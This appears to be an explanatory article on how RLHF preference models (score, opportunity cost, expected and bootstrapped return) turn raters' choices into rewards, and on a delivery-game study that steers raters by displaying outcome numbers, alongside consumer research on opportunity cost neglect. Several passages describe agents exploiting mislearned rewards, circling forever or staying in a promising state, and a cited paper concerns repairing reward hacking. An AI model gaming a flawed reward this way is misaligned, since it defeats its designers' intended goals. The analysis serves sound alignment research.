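# Showing raters outcome information when they compare behaviours, and how it changes the rewards learned from them

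## How a rater's choice becomes a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a high total of numerical rewards. Rewards are easy to specify for a board game, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as 0, but few people could write down a formula for good driving or a helpful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead compare two pieces of behaviour and say which they prefer. An algorithm works out which rewards would explain their answers, and the agent then trains on those rewards.

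Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught agents Atari games and simulated robot locomotion this way, with people giving feedback on about 0.1 per cent of the agents' interactions with their environment. Chatbot developers later adopted the method. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model first learns to imitate answers that people wrote. Raters then compare pairs of its outputs, and reinforcement learning trains the model towards the kind of output they favoured. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, explains that asking for comparisons is practical because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

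Learning rewards from raters' answers requires an assumption about how people choose. Most researchers pick an assumption and hope that people roughly fit it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) asked whether a designer can change the rating screen or the raters' training so that people fit it better.

### One pair of paths

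The experiments use a small delivery game in which a van moves across a grid one cell at a time. Moving onto white road gives a reward of −1, and moving onto brick gives −2. A coin in the cell adds 1 to that reward, and a roadblock subtracts 1. The game ends when the van reaches the destination, for a reward of +50, or hits a sheep, for −50.

A *state* is the situation at one moment, here just the van's position. An *action* is a move the agent makes from a state. A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each step of behaviour, such as the price list above. A *segment* is a short stretch of behaviour, made up of a start state followed by actions and the states they lead to. Segments in these experiments are usually three moves long. Researchers keep them short because people's preferences over long stretches are hard to elicit reliably, as *PAWS* (2026), a method for learning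 from such comparisons, states.

Suppose a rater sees two segments that start from the same cell. In segment A, the van crosses three white cells, one of which has a coin. In segment B, it crosses three empty white cells. She picks A, and the computer stores the two segments with the label ⟨1, 0⟩. If she had picked B, the label would be ⟨0, 1⟩, and if she had chosen "no preference", it would be ⟨0.5, 0.5⟩. The stored data doesn't include rewards or her reasons for choosing.

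To learn anything from that label, the algorithm needs a *preference model*: a rule that turns a reward function into the probability that a person picks one segment over the other. The most common rule adds up the rewards within each segment, takes the difference d, and passes it through the logistic function:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = (sum of rewards in A) − (sum of rewards in B)

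Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. The rewards sum to −2 for segment A and −3 for segment B, so d is 1 and the predicted probability of picking A is 0.73. If A had crossed three plain white cells and B three brick ones, the sums would be −3 and −6, d would be 3, and the probability would rise to 0.95. Raters who follow this rule usually pick the better segment, but make more mistakes when the sums are close.

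The algorithm does not have the price list. It begins with guesses at what road, brick, coins and the rest are worth, uses them to compute the probability of every stored choice, and then adjusts the guesses until the stored choices come out as probable as it can make them. The quantity it lowers is the cross-entropy loss. With (μ₁, μ₂) as the stored label, and summing over all the pairs,

loss = − Σ [ μ₁ log P(A over B) + μ₂ log P(B over A) ]

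When the rater clearly chooses one behaviour, one of the two terms is zero, leaving the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that choice.

| Difference d in favour of A | Probability of picking A | Loss if the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If 100 raters judge the coin pair and 73 pick A, the loss is lowest when d is about 1. Since A and B differ only in the coin, the algorithm assigns a coin a reward of about 1, which is correct.

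The reward gap d has a finite estimate only because 27 of the 100 people disagreed. Their share determines how much better A is estimated to be. If all 100 had picked A, the loss would have kept falling as d grew without limit. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the pattern of people's mistakes. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry rule assumes one particular kind of structured noise, and sets out an alternative for choices that contain no noise.

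Even when the rule is correct, comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding the same amount to every step changes none of the probabilities for segments of equal length, but it can change what the agent ought to do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. If 2 is added to every step, each step gives a reward of 1, and the best plan is never to reach the goal. Pairs in which one path ends the game early help determine the constant, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues included 72 such pairs among 500 in their later experiments.

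Chatbot developers use the same loss to train a larger reward function. It is typically a language model whose output layer has been replaced by a part that gives a single number per answer. Some newer methods skip the separate reward function and adjust the agent's behaviour directly from the comparisons, but they also assume a preference model.

### What the rater values, judges and clicks

"The rater's preference" can refer to at least four things, and the methods in this field act on different ones.

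The algorithm is meant to learn the rater's own reward function, which represents what she values. In ordinary use, nobody can observe this function. The delivery experiments teach every rater the price list beforehand, so the researchers have good reason to think they know what each rater is trying to maximise.

The judgement a rater forms in front of the screen is distinct from her values. She has little time to work out how those values apply to two unfamiliar paths, and she may get it wrong. Knox and colleagues designed the game so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route from most cells is hard to find, which seems reasonably similar to many real tasks.

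The recorded choice contains less information than the rater's judgement. Raters in the 2022 study could pick a path or answer "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. Chatbot raters have sometimes marked their preference on an eight-point scale from strongly for one answer to strongly for the other, but Lambert notes that developers reduce this to a binary signal before they train the reward model.

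Finally, the algorithm relies on a preference model, which is an assumption about how the rater made the choice. The designer makes this assumption, and the rater has usually never heard of it.

A mismatch between her judgement and that assumption can distort the learned rewards even if she makes no mistakes. Knox and colleagues describe two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall and will crash, but the segment stops just before it does, so it contains no penalty. The other starts out in danger of crashing but swerves clear with a scrape, and a sensible rater prefers this segment despite the penalty for the scrape.

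For illustration, suppose the scrape has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0. Under the sum-of-rewards rule, d is −1 for the scraping car, so the model predicts that only 27 in 100 raters will choose it. If 95 do, the algorithm has to learn rewards that total about 3 more for the scraping segment than for the other. It could do this by penalising driving at walls, which would be fairly harmless, or by rewarding scrapes, and this pair alone doesn't determine which. Using more raters, or more careful ones, would only make the estimate of the same wrong difference more precise.

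Errors of this kind matter more once training starts, because the agent then searches for the behaviour with the highest learned reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as a weighted mix of real quality and a spurious feature that raters happened to reward. Hard optimisation pushes a system towards outputs that score highly on this mix, which are not necessarily good.

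In practice, the problem is often less serious than the car example suggests. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows what happens when people choose by opportunity cost (how much a decision loses compared with the best one available) but the algorithm assumes that they sum rewards. The algorithm then learns estimates of how far each action falls short of the best action, not rewards. If the estimates are exact, an agent that treats them as rewards still behaves optimally, because the best action in every state gets 0 and everything else gets less, so picking the highest number each time is the right policy.

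Inexact estimates can mislead the agent when a route loops back to where it started. If the learned numbers around even one such loop add up to slightly more than zero, the agent does best by circling for ever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent will end the task even where carrying on would be better. The authors compared this mistaken use of the numbers with the correct one over 1,080 simulated runs, and performance differed in 75. That small share is reassuring, but the raters in those runs were programs that chose by opportunity cost, with or without logistic noise. Real people presumably follow no single rule, and the authors warn against trusting the usual assumption on the strength of this result.

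### The plain screen

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' baseline screen shows raters two paths on the delivery map with the question "Which path do you prefer?" It doesn't show rewards, totals, or what the van could still achieve after its third move. The researchers chose the wording to avoid pushing raters towards any preference model, and they meant the procedure to resemble how feedback is usually collected.

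Before comparing paths, raters read the price list and drive the van around practice maps that each teach one or two features of the game. In most of the experiments, each rater then labels 50 pairs. A survey afterwards tests whether they understood the task, and the researchers discard the data of anyone who scores poorly or who ever preferred a path that ends in a sheep to one that does not.

Even so, a rater can take "prefer" to mean the path that has earned more so far, the one that leaves the van better placed, or the one that shows better driving, and nothing on the screen indicates which is meant. The chatbot screens that Lambert reproduces also present two answers to choose between. He describes their design as more art than science, since the effect of subtle changes is not well studied.

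### Change the model or change the screen

One way to fix the mismatch is to change the model to match how people choose. In the main example, a 2022 study, Knox and colleagues replaced the sum of rewards with opportunity cost and tested both rules on 1,812 choices from 50 raters. The average loss was 0.62 with the sum of rewards and 0.57 with opportunity cost, compared with 0.69 for a model that always gives both options equal probability.

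The improvement is real but modest. A loss of 0.57 means that the better model assigned the choices people actually made a geometric mean probability of about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the older rule. Some of the remaining loss must come from pairs that were close to a tie, which no model could predict well. The better rule also takes more computation, because the algorithm has to re-estimate the best achievable outcome for each set of rewards it tries.

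The other remedy is to keep the model and change what raters see on the screen, or the instructions they read beforehand, so that their choices fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, any model will describe human choices imperfectly, since people differ from one another and are subject to influences that are hard to write into a formula. Second, a designer who had a perfect description of human choice might still want raters to follow a different rule, because the algorithm for it is simpler, needs fewer comparisons or comes with a mathematical guarantee. In their experiments, displaying the relevant numbers shifts raters' choices. They intend this to change only how raters' values lead to choices, not the values themselves.

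A designer can both improve the model of human preference and get people to conform to a model, and Knox and colleagues called for work on both in 2023. This matters less for chatbots so far, because their raters mostly compare single answers, and the competing preference models are largely the same over a single step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to be most useful for language models when training involves longer chains of decisions.

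## What a rater may be judging: score, opportunity cost or expected outcome

A van stands in a corridor, with the goal five moves to its right and a coin in each of the three cells to its left. A plain step gives a reward of −1, a step onto a coin cell gives 0, and the final step onto the goal gives 50. Coins stay in place, so the van can cross the same one repeatedly and get 0 each time. A rater sees two segments that start from this position, one in which the van moves three cells right and one in which it moves three cells left.

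The van that went left has the higher score so far, 0 against −3. The van that went right is within two moves of the goal, while the other is eight moves away. Anyone designing a preference model has to specify whether the rater's choice was based on the scores or on the vans' positions.

### Three numbers for one segment

The *partial return*, or score, is the sum of the rewards within the segment:

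score = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁

Here r₀ is the reward for the first move and n is the number of moves. The two scores differ by 3, so the logistic rule gives a probability of 0.95 that a rater picks left. The calculation does not include anything that could happen after the third move.

*Regret*, or opportunity cost, compares each move with the best one available, and it needs two further quantities. V*(s) is the best achievable score from state s, meaning the highest total an agent can expect from there on if it acts optimally. At the van's starting cell this is 46, because the direct route has four plain steps and then the goal. Q*(s, a) is the total the agent can expect if it makes move a now and acts optimally afterwards. The regret of a single move is V* minus Q*, which is 0 for a best move and positive for any other. For a whole segment,

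regret = Σ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

All three moves to the right lie on the best route, so their regret is 0. The first move to the left earns 0 but has a regret of 1, because the van can then earn at most 45, since it loses 1 when it returns to the plain starting cell. The next two moves have no regret, because the coins cancel the penalty for moving in either direction. Less regret is better, so the model reverses the subtraction, and the probability of picking right is the logistic function of 1 − 0, or 0.73.

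The *change in expected return* depends on where the segment began, what it earned and where it ended:

change in expected return = score + V*(end) − V*(start)

| | Three moves right | Three moves left |
|---|---|---|
| Score | −3 | 0 |
| Best achievable score from the final cell | 49 | 45 |
| Best final total | 46 | 45 |
| Opportunity cost | 0 | 1 |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −1 |

The bottom two rows differ only in sign, and this is no accident of the corridor. When every move has a certain effect, Q* is just the reward for the move plus the best achievable score from the next cell. The regret of three moves is then

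[V*(s₀) − r₀ − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − r₁ − V*(s₂)] + [V*(s₂) − r₂ − V*(s₃)]

V*(s₁) and V*(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves V*(s₀) minus the score minus V*(s₃), which is the change in expected return with its sign reversed. In a task without chance, the two models therefore make the same predictions about every pair.

If both segments start from the same state, V*(start) is the same for both and cancels out of the difference, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note. Someone judging the corridor pair by opportunity cost therefore only has to compare the best final totals, 46 and 45.

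The starting value matters again when segments start from different positions. Suppose another van begins on the far coin cell and drives three cells to the right. Its score is −1, it can still earn 46 from where it ends, and its best final total is 45. The van that wandered left from the middle also has a best final total of 45. The new van drove perfectly from a worse position, while the earlier one wasted a point, and only a rule that includes the starting value distinguishes them. Knox and colleagues tested a rule that omits it, because people might plausibly ignore where a segment began. The reward functions they learned with opportunity cost were as good as or better than those learned with that rule.

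All the rules agree when two segments have the same starting point, involve no chance and run to the end of the task. No future is left to estimate, so comparing scores is the same as comparing opportunity costs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the disagreement between rules in this way. It simulates raters who compare whole runs, because labelling short segments by score gives answers that don't match human judgement. However, a single judgement of a long run gives little information about which of its steps led to that judgement.

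### A winning lottery ticket

Opportunity cost and change in expected return differ when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has a 1 in 100 chance of paying 100. Buying it is worth −1 on average and keeping the money is worth 0, so buying has an opportunity cost of 1. A rater watches a clip that ends after the draw but before any prize is paid.

| | Keeps the money | Buys and wins | Buys and loses |
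|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Opportunity cost | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in expected return | 0 | +98 | −2 |

Comparing the winning buyer with someone who keeps the money gives a different result under each of the three measures. By score, the buyer is 2 behind. By change in expected return, the buyer is 98 ahead and almost certain to be preferred. By opportunity cost, the buyer made a poor decision, exactly as poor as the losing buyer's, because the draw doesn't affect this measure.

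The two quantities differ by luck:

change in expected return = luck − regret

Luck here means how much better the outcome was than the agent could have expected when it chose. It is 99 for the winning ticket and −1 for the losing one. Luck averages out to zero over many draws, so the *average* change in expected return from buying is −1, which is the opportunity cost with its sign reversed, but a rater sees only one draw at a time.

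Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the delivery game to create the same disagreement. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another at random, and one exit has a sheep on it. A bad decision can therefore lead to a good result, in which case the expected-return rule favours that van and the opportunity-cost rule does not.

It isn't obvious which answer a sensible person would give. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either the decision or its result, and that their training or the interface can influence which one they judge.

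### How people chose

Knox and colleagues introduced the opportunity-cost model of rater choice in a 2022 paper, where it predicted human choices modestly better than the score model did. They scaled the rewards separately for each model, so the advantage does not come from one model having a better-suited noise level. Several details of the study affect how strong this evidence is.

The most direct evidence that raters look beyond the score comes from a separate test of pairs whose scores differed by a fixed amount. The change in the van's prospects still predicted raters' choices, with rank correlations of at least 0.3 at both of the score gaps that had enough data. So raters were responding to something about the start and end positions that the score leaves out, whether or not they were computing anything like regret.

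The researchers deliberately oversampled pairs where score and opportunity cost rank the two segments differently. This was a good way to tell the models apart, but the difference in loss would probably be smaller on random pairs, where the two rules agree more often.

The raters were also a select group. The researchers recruited 143 people, dropped 58 for poor survey answers and another 35 for preferring a path into a sheep, and kept 50. Those 50 are presumably better than average at recognising good moves, which biases the results towards a model that assumes people can do this. But the designers also made the best routes hard to find, which should bias the results against that model. It is hard to say how these two effects balance.

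The opportunity-cost model's advantage carried over to the learned rewards, mostly when data was scarce. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 choices, it more often produced rewards that led to near-optimal driving. With about 180 or more, both models always did, but the score model needed a second batch of pairs that the researchers had collected solely to improve its performance. Without that batch, its rewards made the van drive worse than it would have by moving at random.

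None of this applies to the lottery ticket example, because the delivery game in that study involved no chance. The data therefore supports opportunity cost and change in expected return equally. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note this and treat the two as separate models from then on.

### What choices can reveal in principle

How people choose is a separate question from how much an algorithm could learn if they followed a given rule. Knox and colleagues imagined an infinite dataset in which a model labels every possible pair of segments over and over, and asked whether the labels determine which plans are optimal.

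They proved that the labels determine the set of optimal plans when raters judge opportunity cost, or regret. Regret can't fall below 0, and a segment reaches 0 only if every move in it is a best move. The segments that no other segment beats are therefore exactly the optimal ones. Together they contain all the best moves in each state, which define the full set of optimal plans. Any reward function that reproduces all the labels must rank the segments the same way, so it must have the same optimal plans. The proof holds whether or not the choices contain noise.

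Score has no such guarantee. In one of their counterexamples, an agent can play safe for 0 or take a gamble that pays either a prize or −10 with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a person who always picks the higher score will prefer the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss, so the labels are identical and can't show whether to gamble. Someone who judges by opportunity cost would favour the gamble, win or lose, when the prize is 11, and the safe option when it is 9. Judging by change in expected return fails here in the same way as judging by score, because those choices also depend on how the gamble turned out.

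The other counterexample is deterministic. Suppose an agent can quit at once for a reward of −10 or leave by a two-step detour. The detour is better if each step has a reward of −4, but worse if each has a reward of −6. A rater who sees one step at a time and judges by score prefers a single detour step to quitting in both cases, so her answers don't show whether the detour's total reward is below −10.

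Noise can weaken both counterexamples. If raters make logistic errors, the share who pick the win over the safe option depends on the size of the prize, so an algorithm with enough data can infer that size. Knox and colleagues reply that relying on people to err in one precise pattern is an undesirable crutch. They also show that score can fail even with noise, because comparing scores cannot detect a constant added to the reward at every step. The theorem is an advantage for opportunity cost, but it assumes a dataset nobody will ever have, from raters who know the best move in every situation.

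### When the rater is wrong about the future

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, attacked that last assumption. People often want AI systems for exactly those decisions they can't make well themselves, so it seems odd to interpret their choices as if they knew the optimal plan. Their alternative is the *bootstrapped return*:

bootstrapped return = score + V(end)

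It looks like the best final total, but V is now what the rater believes the van will go on to collect, and that belief may be wrong.

Their main example is a robot on a grid that has to reach a treasure quickly. A person who mistakenly thinks that the grid wraps round, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, will prefer a path that runs to the left edge. A rater could make a similar mistake in the corridor by believing that one more move past the last coin leads straight to the goal. She would then think that the best final total is 50 for going left and 46 for going right, so she would pick left with a probability of 0.98.

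An algorithm that assumes opportunity cost computes V* from the true map, which has no shortcut. It can explain her choice only by putting extra reward on the cells to the left, and an agent trained on those rewards may go there and stay. An algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return learns V alongside the rewards, so it can attribute her choice to a high estimate of the left end's value without changing the rewards. Pairs that end in the same cell help it separate V from the rewards, because V cancels and the choice depends only on rewards. An agent given the correct rewards and the true map drives to the right.

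The paper supports this with a theorem, which assumes that the rater's preferences over complete futures fit some reward function and that she prefers a segment whenever she prefers the future she imagines following it. Her beliefs about the future can be inaccurate, but she must imagine it in the same way after every segment and think that no segment permanently changes how often the agent visits each state. Under these assumptions, some combination of rewards and beliefs fits her choices, and the rewards in any combination that fits rank futures as she does.

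In a simulation without human raters, two programs with the same goal but different beliefs about walls led the learner to the same reward function. On a grid of 25 cells, it took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of the rewards. The researchers had made the problem harder by removing pairs with a shared end, and restoring those pairs sped up learning. Still, separating beliefs from goals seems to take many comparisons.

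Marklund and Van Roy also compared what happens when the algorithm assumes the wrong rule. Score is bootstrapped return with V set to zero everywhere, so a learner that assumes bootstrapped return also works for people who choose by score, but the reverse doesn't hold. If people choose by opportunity cost and are wrong about how the world works, none of the three learning rules is guaranteed to recover what they want.

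In the 2026 version of their paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge the proposal but leave the bootstrapped version to future work. They describe change in expected return as closely related, except that it assumes optimal play and a rater who knows how the environment works. Assuming that raters know the environment is reasonable in their experiments, since raters practise on maps before they judge anything. It would be much less safe for a rater comparing two plans for a company's finances.

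*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026), a later proposal, also has raters look ahead, but it assumes that they add to the score what they expect the *observed* agent to earn next if it carries on as it has been. This makes a large difference in the corridor. Opportunity cost counts the leftward trip as a loss of only 1 because it assumes that the van will turn round and drive perfectly from then on. A rater who has just watched the van make three moves away from the goal may expect it to wander among the coins for ever, for a total of 0. She is then comparing 0 with 46 and will almost certainly pick correctly.

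This seems a plausible account of how people judge a video of an unfamiliar agent, and it requires less of them than knowing the optimal plan. But Assmus and colleagues proposed the model to support a training algorithm. In their robotics experiments, a program generated the preferences from the rewards the agent later received, so the experiments provide no evidence that human raters choose this way.

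### What a wrong assumption costs

The 2023 work by Knox's group suggested that assuming the wrong model often does little harm, at least when an algorithm mistakes opportunity costs for rewards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) found a much worse case, in which people choose by bootstrapped return but the algorithm assumes they choose by score. If the pairs are single steps from a shared state, and there are enough of them to link all the states, the learned reward for a state equals its value plus a constant. The algorithm then treats how promising a state is as how good it is to be there.

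Their example has three states. In the first, the agent usually waits a long time and gets a reward of 0. It then reaches a stepping stone, where its reward is −1 for every step it stays. From there it can move to a large prize, after which it goes back to waiting. The stepping stone is valuable because the prize comes next, but an agent that receives this value as its reward does best by staying there for ever. It then gets −1 at each step and never collects the prize, which is as bad as any policy can do by the person's own standard.

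The two results are compatible because the rewards are assigned differently. Opportunity costs score moves, and a move that makes no progress gets a negative number, so an agent gains nothing by standing still. In the three-state example, the learned rewards are attached to states, so an agent can keep collecting reward by staying in a promising one. Marklund and colleagues expect this to cause trouble where large rewards are hard to revisit and the states leading up to them are easy to stay in. But they proved it only for their small example, using a learned reward that matches the value function more closely than they expect in practice.

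### Describing people and instructing them

Score is the weakest of these models as a description of raters. The delivery data shows that people consider where a segment leads, and Marklund and Van Roy point out that the rewards Christiano and colleagues learned in 2017 under the score assumption also reflected future rewards. In the later delivery experiments, raters still leaned towards opportunity cost without being steered. The evidence doesn't settle how people look ahead. No human data reported here distinguishes optimal continuations from believed or extrapolated ones, and the three may be hard to separate at all in a game that every rater has studied beforehand.

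Score looks better as a rule that one might want raters to follow. It is easy for a person to add up and for an algorithm to learn from. Another advantage, which its critics' own analysis brings out, is that a rater who judges only what happened within the segment can't pass on mistaken beliefs about what happens next. But she has to ignore what happens next, which she would naturally consider, and the algorithm loses whatever she knew about it.

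Each choice carries more information when raters judge by opportunity cost. Knox and colleagues generated 100 random delivery maps and let each model of how raters choose learn from its own simulated choices, as if raters conformed to it perfectly. Opportunity cost led to near-optimal driving more often at every size of dataset, with and without noise. Unlike the expected-return rule, it also protects the learned rewards from luck. However, it takes more computation and requires a rater who can recognise good play. Contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method that derives the agent's behaviour directly from choices made by opportunity cost, avoids much of the computation but still needs such a rater.

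Change in expected return is attractive mainly because people can understand it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this formula to teach raters to judge by opportunity cost in a game without chance, because it is the simpler idea. In a game with chance, the formula can no longer stand in for opportunity cost, and a designer has to decide whether good luck should count in a behaviour's favour.

Knox and colleagues had already suggested in 2022 that researchers could use the rating screen to nudge people towards judging by opportunity cost, or by any other rule with attractive properties. This would partly answer the objection that raters don't know the best plan, since the screen can show them a number they could not have worked out, provided the designer has it.

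## Putting outcome information on the screen in plain words

Most people who rate behaviour online for a few dollars would not know how to use V*(start) − score − V*(end), so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to name and explain each such quantity before using it to steer raters. In the display experiment, raters saw the numbers on the screen while they compared paths. In the training experiment, they learned to calculate the numbers and then compared paths without seeing them. The two experiments use different labels, and the words in quotation marks below are the researchers' own.

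| Formal term | Label | Explanation for raters |
|---|---|---|
| **Display experiment** | | |
| Score (partial return) | "score" | What the route has earned, item by item |
| V*(start) | "best possible score from start" | "the most money the vehicle could have made from the start" |
| Score + V*(end) | "best possible score given your moves" | The most money the vehicle can make in total, counting the route so far |
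| Regret | "opportunity cost" | "minimum amount of money lost by taking your route instead of the best route" |
| **Training experiment** | | |
| Score (partial return) | "score so far" | The rewards up to now, added up |
| V*(end) | "biggest possible score increase" | The most the van can still add from where it stands |
| Score + V*(end) | "biggest possible final score" | The "score so far" plus the "biggest possible score increase" |

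The word "minimum" in the explanation of opportunity cost is accurate. A van that has wasted 1 point may waste more later, so 1 is the least it will lose.

The "biggest possible final score" is the best final total, although the researchers describe it as their jargon-free name for regret. This total is certain to rank paths in the same order as regret only if they start in the same cell. In the training experiment, both paths in every pair did, so the researchers never had to explain V*(start) there.

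The shortcut would have failed in the display experiment because the two paths in each pair of the first batch started in different cells. Raters needed V*(start) or the opportunity cost to distinguish a van that started in a poor position and drove perfectly from one that wasted a point.

Words like "most" and "biggest possible" are also accurate only in a game without chance. V* is an average over chance outcomes, but a layperson would probably take "the most money the vehicle could have made" to mean the luckiest result. For the lottery ticket, that would be a gain of 98, whereas buying is worth −1 on average. In their experiment with random tunnels, the researchers changed only the question, so they avoided this problem. A designer who wanted to display the numbers there would need a phrase like "average final score with the best driving", which is more accurate but harder to grasp.

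### From practice drive to comparison

The raters in the display experiment were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They first learned the rules of the game in terms of money: the aim is to make a profit, and driving uses up gas. They then drove the van around practice maps with all four numbers on the screen.

In the corridor, a rater who drove one cell right would see the score fall to −1, while the best possible score given her moves stayed at 46 and the opportunity cost stayed at 0. If she drove one cell left instead, the score would be 0, but the best possible score would drop to 45 and the opportunity cost would rise to 1. A few drives like this show that a route can lose money at every step and still be the best one, which is hard to convey in a definition.

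Every group, including the control group, practised with all four numbers. This made the groups easier to compare, because they differed only in what they could see while judging. But it also introduced the control raters to opportunity cost, which ordinary raters have usually never had explained to them. If practice alone encouraged the control raters to look ahead, the experiment would understate how much an opportunity-cost display changes the choices of someone new to the idea.

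Each rater then compared between 35 and 50 pairs of paths, under the question "Which shows better behavior?" For the corridor pair, the three groups would have seen the following:

| Group | Van that goes right | Van that goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Score −3 (gas −3) | Score 0 (gas −3, coins +3) |
| Opportunity cost | Best from start 46, best given moves 46, opportunity cost 0 | Best from start 46, best given moves 45, opportunity cost 1 |
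| Control | No numbers | No numbers |

The researchers did not tell raters to use the numbers. Raters who thought the numbers irrelevant could ignore them and judge from the map, so the experiment tested whether just showing the numbers would change their choices.

After the comparisons, raters in the display experiment answered seven questions about the aim of the game and what happens when the van meets a house, a sheep, a roadblock or a brick road. The researchers discarded the data from anyone who scored below 4.5 out of 7, a threshold they chose from the distribution of scores.

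None of the survey questions tested whether raters knew what "opportunity cost" meant. The closest were two on whether driving into a roadblock or onto brick is ever a good choice. It sometimes is, and to see why, a rater has to understand that a costly step can pay off later. But a rater could get both questions wrong and still pass, so the survey shows that raters knew the rules, but not how many understood the numbers. An extra question on which of two sample routes had lost less money compared with the best route would have helped. The training experiment did include such a check, in which raters calculated the quantities for sample paths and received feedback.

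### How much to compute for the rater

The score screen showed a total and its components. Raters could check these against the map, which might make them more willing to rely on the total. The opportunity-cost screen was harder to check. Raters could easily confirm that 46 minus 45 is 1, but to confirm the 46 they would have had to find the best route themselves, which is hard in this game.

Showing components also gives raters more numbers to rely on. A rater in the opportunity-cost group might have compared only the best possible scores given the moves, which works for pairs with the same start but can fail for others. She also had to remember that higher is better for that score and lower is better for opportunity cost. The training labels are simpler in this respect because higher is better for all of them.

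The two displays differed in the amount of information as well as its kind. The opportunity-cost screen showed three numbers per path but not the score, while the score screen showed nothing about the future. If one display influenced raters more than the other, the amount of information or the layout could be the reason.

Money was a sensible unit for this game because it puts gas, coins and crashes on one familiar scale. It would be less natural in a task where the rewards stand for safety or honesty. A designer could use points there instead, but points mean little to raters until they have practised with them.

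The researchers also did the subtraction for the raters. This saves little arithmetic when the numbers are 46 and 45. Showing raters a loss instead of two abstract totals may matter more, and consumer psychologists have studied what happens when this kind of loss becomes visible.

### Reminding people what they give up

In *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (2009), Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues asked 150 students to imagine they could buy a DVD for $14.99. For some students, the alternative was worded "Not buy this entertaining video", and for others it was "Keep the $14.99 for other purchases". The share who would buy was 75 per cent with the first wording and 55 per cent with the second, although the second added no new information, since anyone who doesn't buy the DVD keeps the money.

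The same thing happened when the researchers worked out the price difference for buyers. They offered 196 people a choice between a $399 iPod, a $299 iPod and neither. About half declined both. Among the rest, the share choosing the cheaper iPod rose from 37 to 73 per cent when its description ended with "leaving you $100 in cash". In a test with real money, 88 students who had just earned $10 chose between a $10 mug and a $3.99 mug. A similar phrase raised the cheaper mug's share from 40 to 60 per cent, a result of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05).

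Another of their experiments is directly relevant to the choice of labels. Business students chose between a $700 stereo and a $1,000 stereo, and 59 per cent took the cheaper one. When the description of the expensive stereo began "Spend $300 more", 51 per cent took the cheaper one, which is not a significant change. When the description of the cheaper stereo ended "leaving you $300", 82 per cent took it. Both phrases stated the price difference, but only the second got people to think of what else the money could buy. The "leaving you $300" version also listed the stereos in the opposite order, which could account for some of the gap.

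If the result holds, raters might respond differently to an "opportunity cost" of 1 than to a "best possible score given your moves" of 45, even where both imply the same choice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not compare labels for the same quantity within one experiment, so their data can't show whether they do.

Frederick and colleagues also checked whether people would think of opportunity costs if they thought harder. They asked some students to list the advantages and disadvantages of each stereo before choosing. The reminder had about the same effect on these students as on those who chose straight away. It raised the cheaper stereo's share from 70 to 86 per cent among students who made lists, and from 66 to 87 per cent among those who didn't. In their lists, 30 per cent of the students who saw the reminder mentioned other things they could buy, compared with 13 per cent of those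 who didn't see it. This suggests that asking raters to take more care works less well than showing them what they have left out.

Later studies found smaller effects. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, pooled 39 experiments with about 12,000 participants. The average effect was 0.22 standard deviations (Cohen's d), or 0.16 without the 2009 experiments. A reminder multiplied the odds that people would move away from the option in front of them by 1.48, or by 1.34 without the 2009 data. If half of people would decline a purchase anyway, about 60 per cent would decline it after a reminder, or about 57 per cent using the estimate without the 2009 data.

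Results vary a good deal around the average. Persson and Tinghög (2020), in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, tested 957 people, drawn from the Swedish public and from international experts on health-care priorities. Those acting as policymakers were six to ten percentage points less likely to invest in a public health programme when reminded of other uses for the money. An unpublished experiment of theirs on rationing health care found no effect. Nearly all the experiments that Maguire and colleagues pooled used hypothetical choices, and their tests for publication bias were positive until they removed the 2009 experiments. They also cite an argument that people sometimes overestimate opportunity costs because a forgone benefit feels like a loss. A screen that describes a gap as "money lost" might provoke the same reaction.

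None of these effect sizes predicts how strongly a rating screen will influence people. The reminder only redirects a shopper's attention, since she already knows that she keeps the money she doesn't spend. One reason to expect a larger effect in the delivery game is that raters often can't work out the best route from a cell, so the screen gives them information they didn't have.

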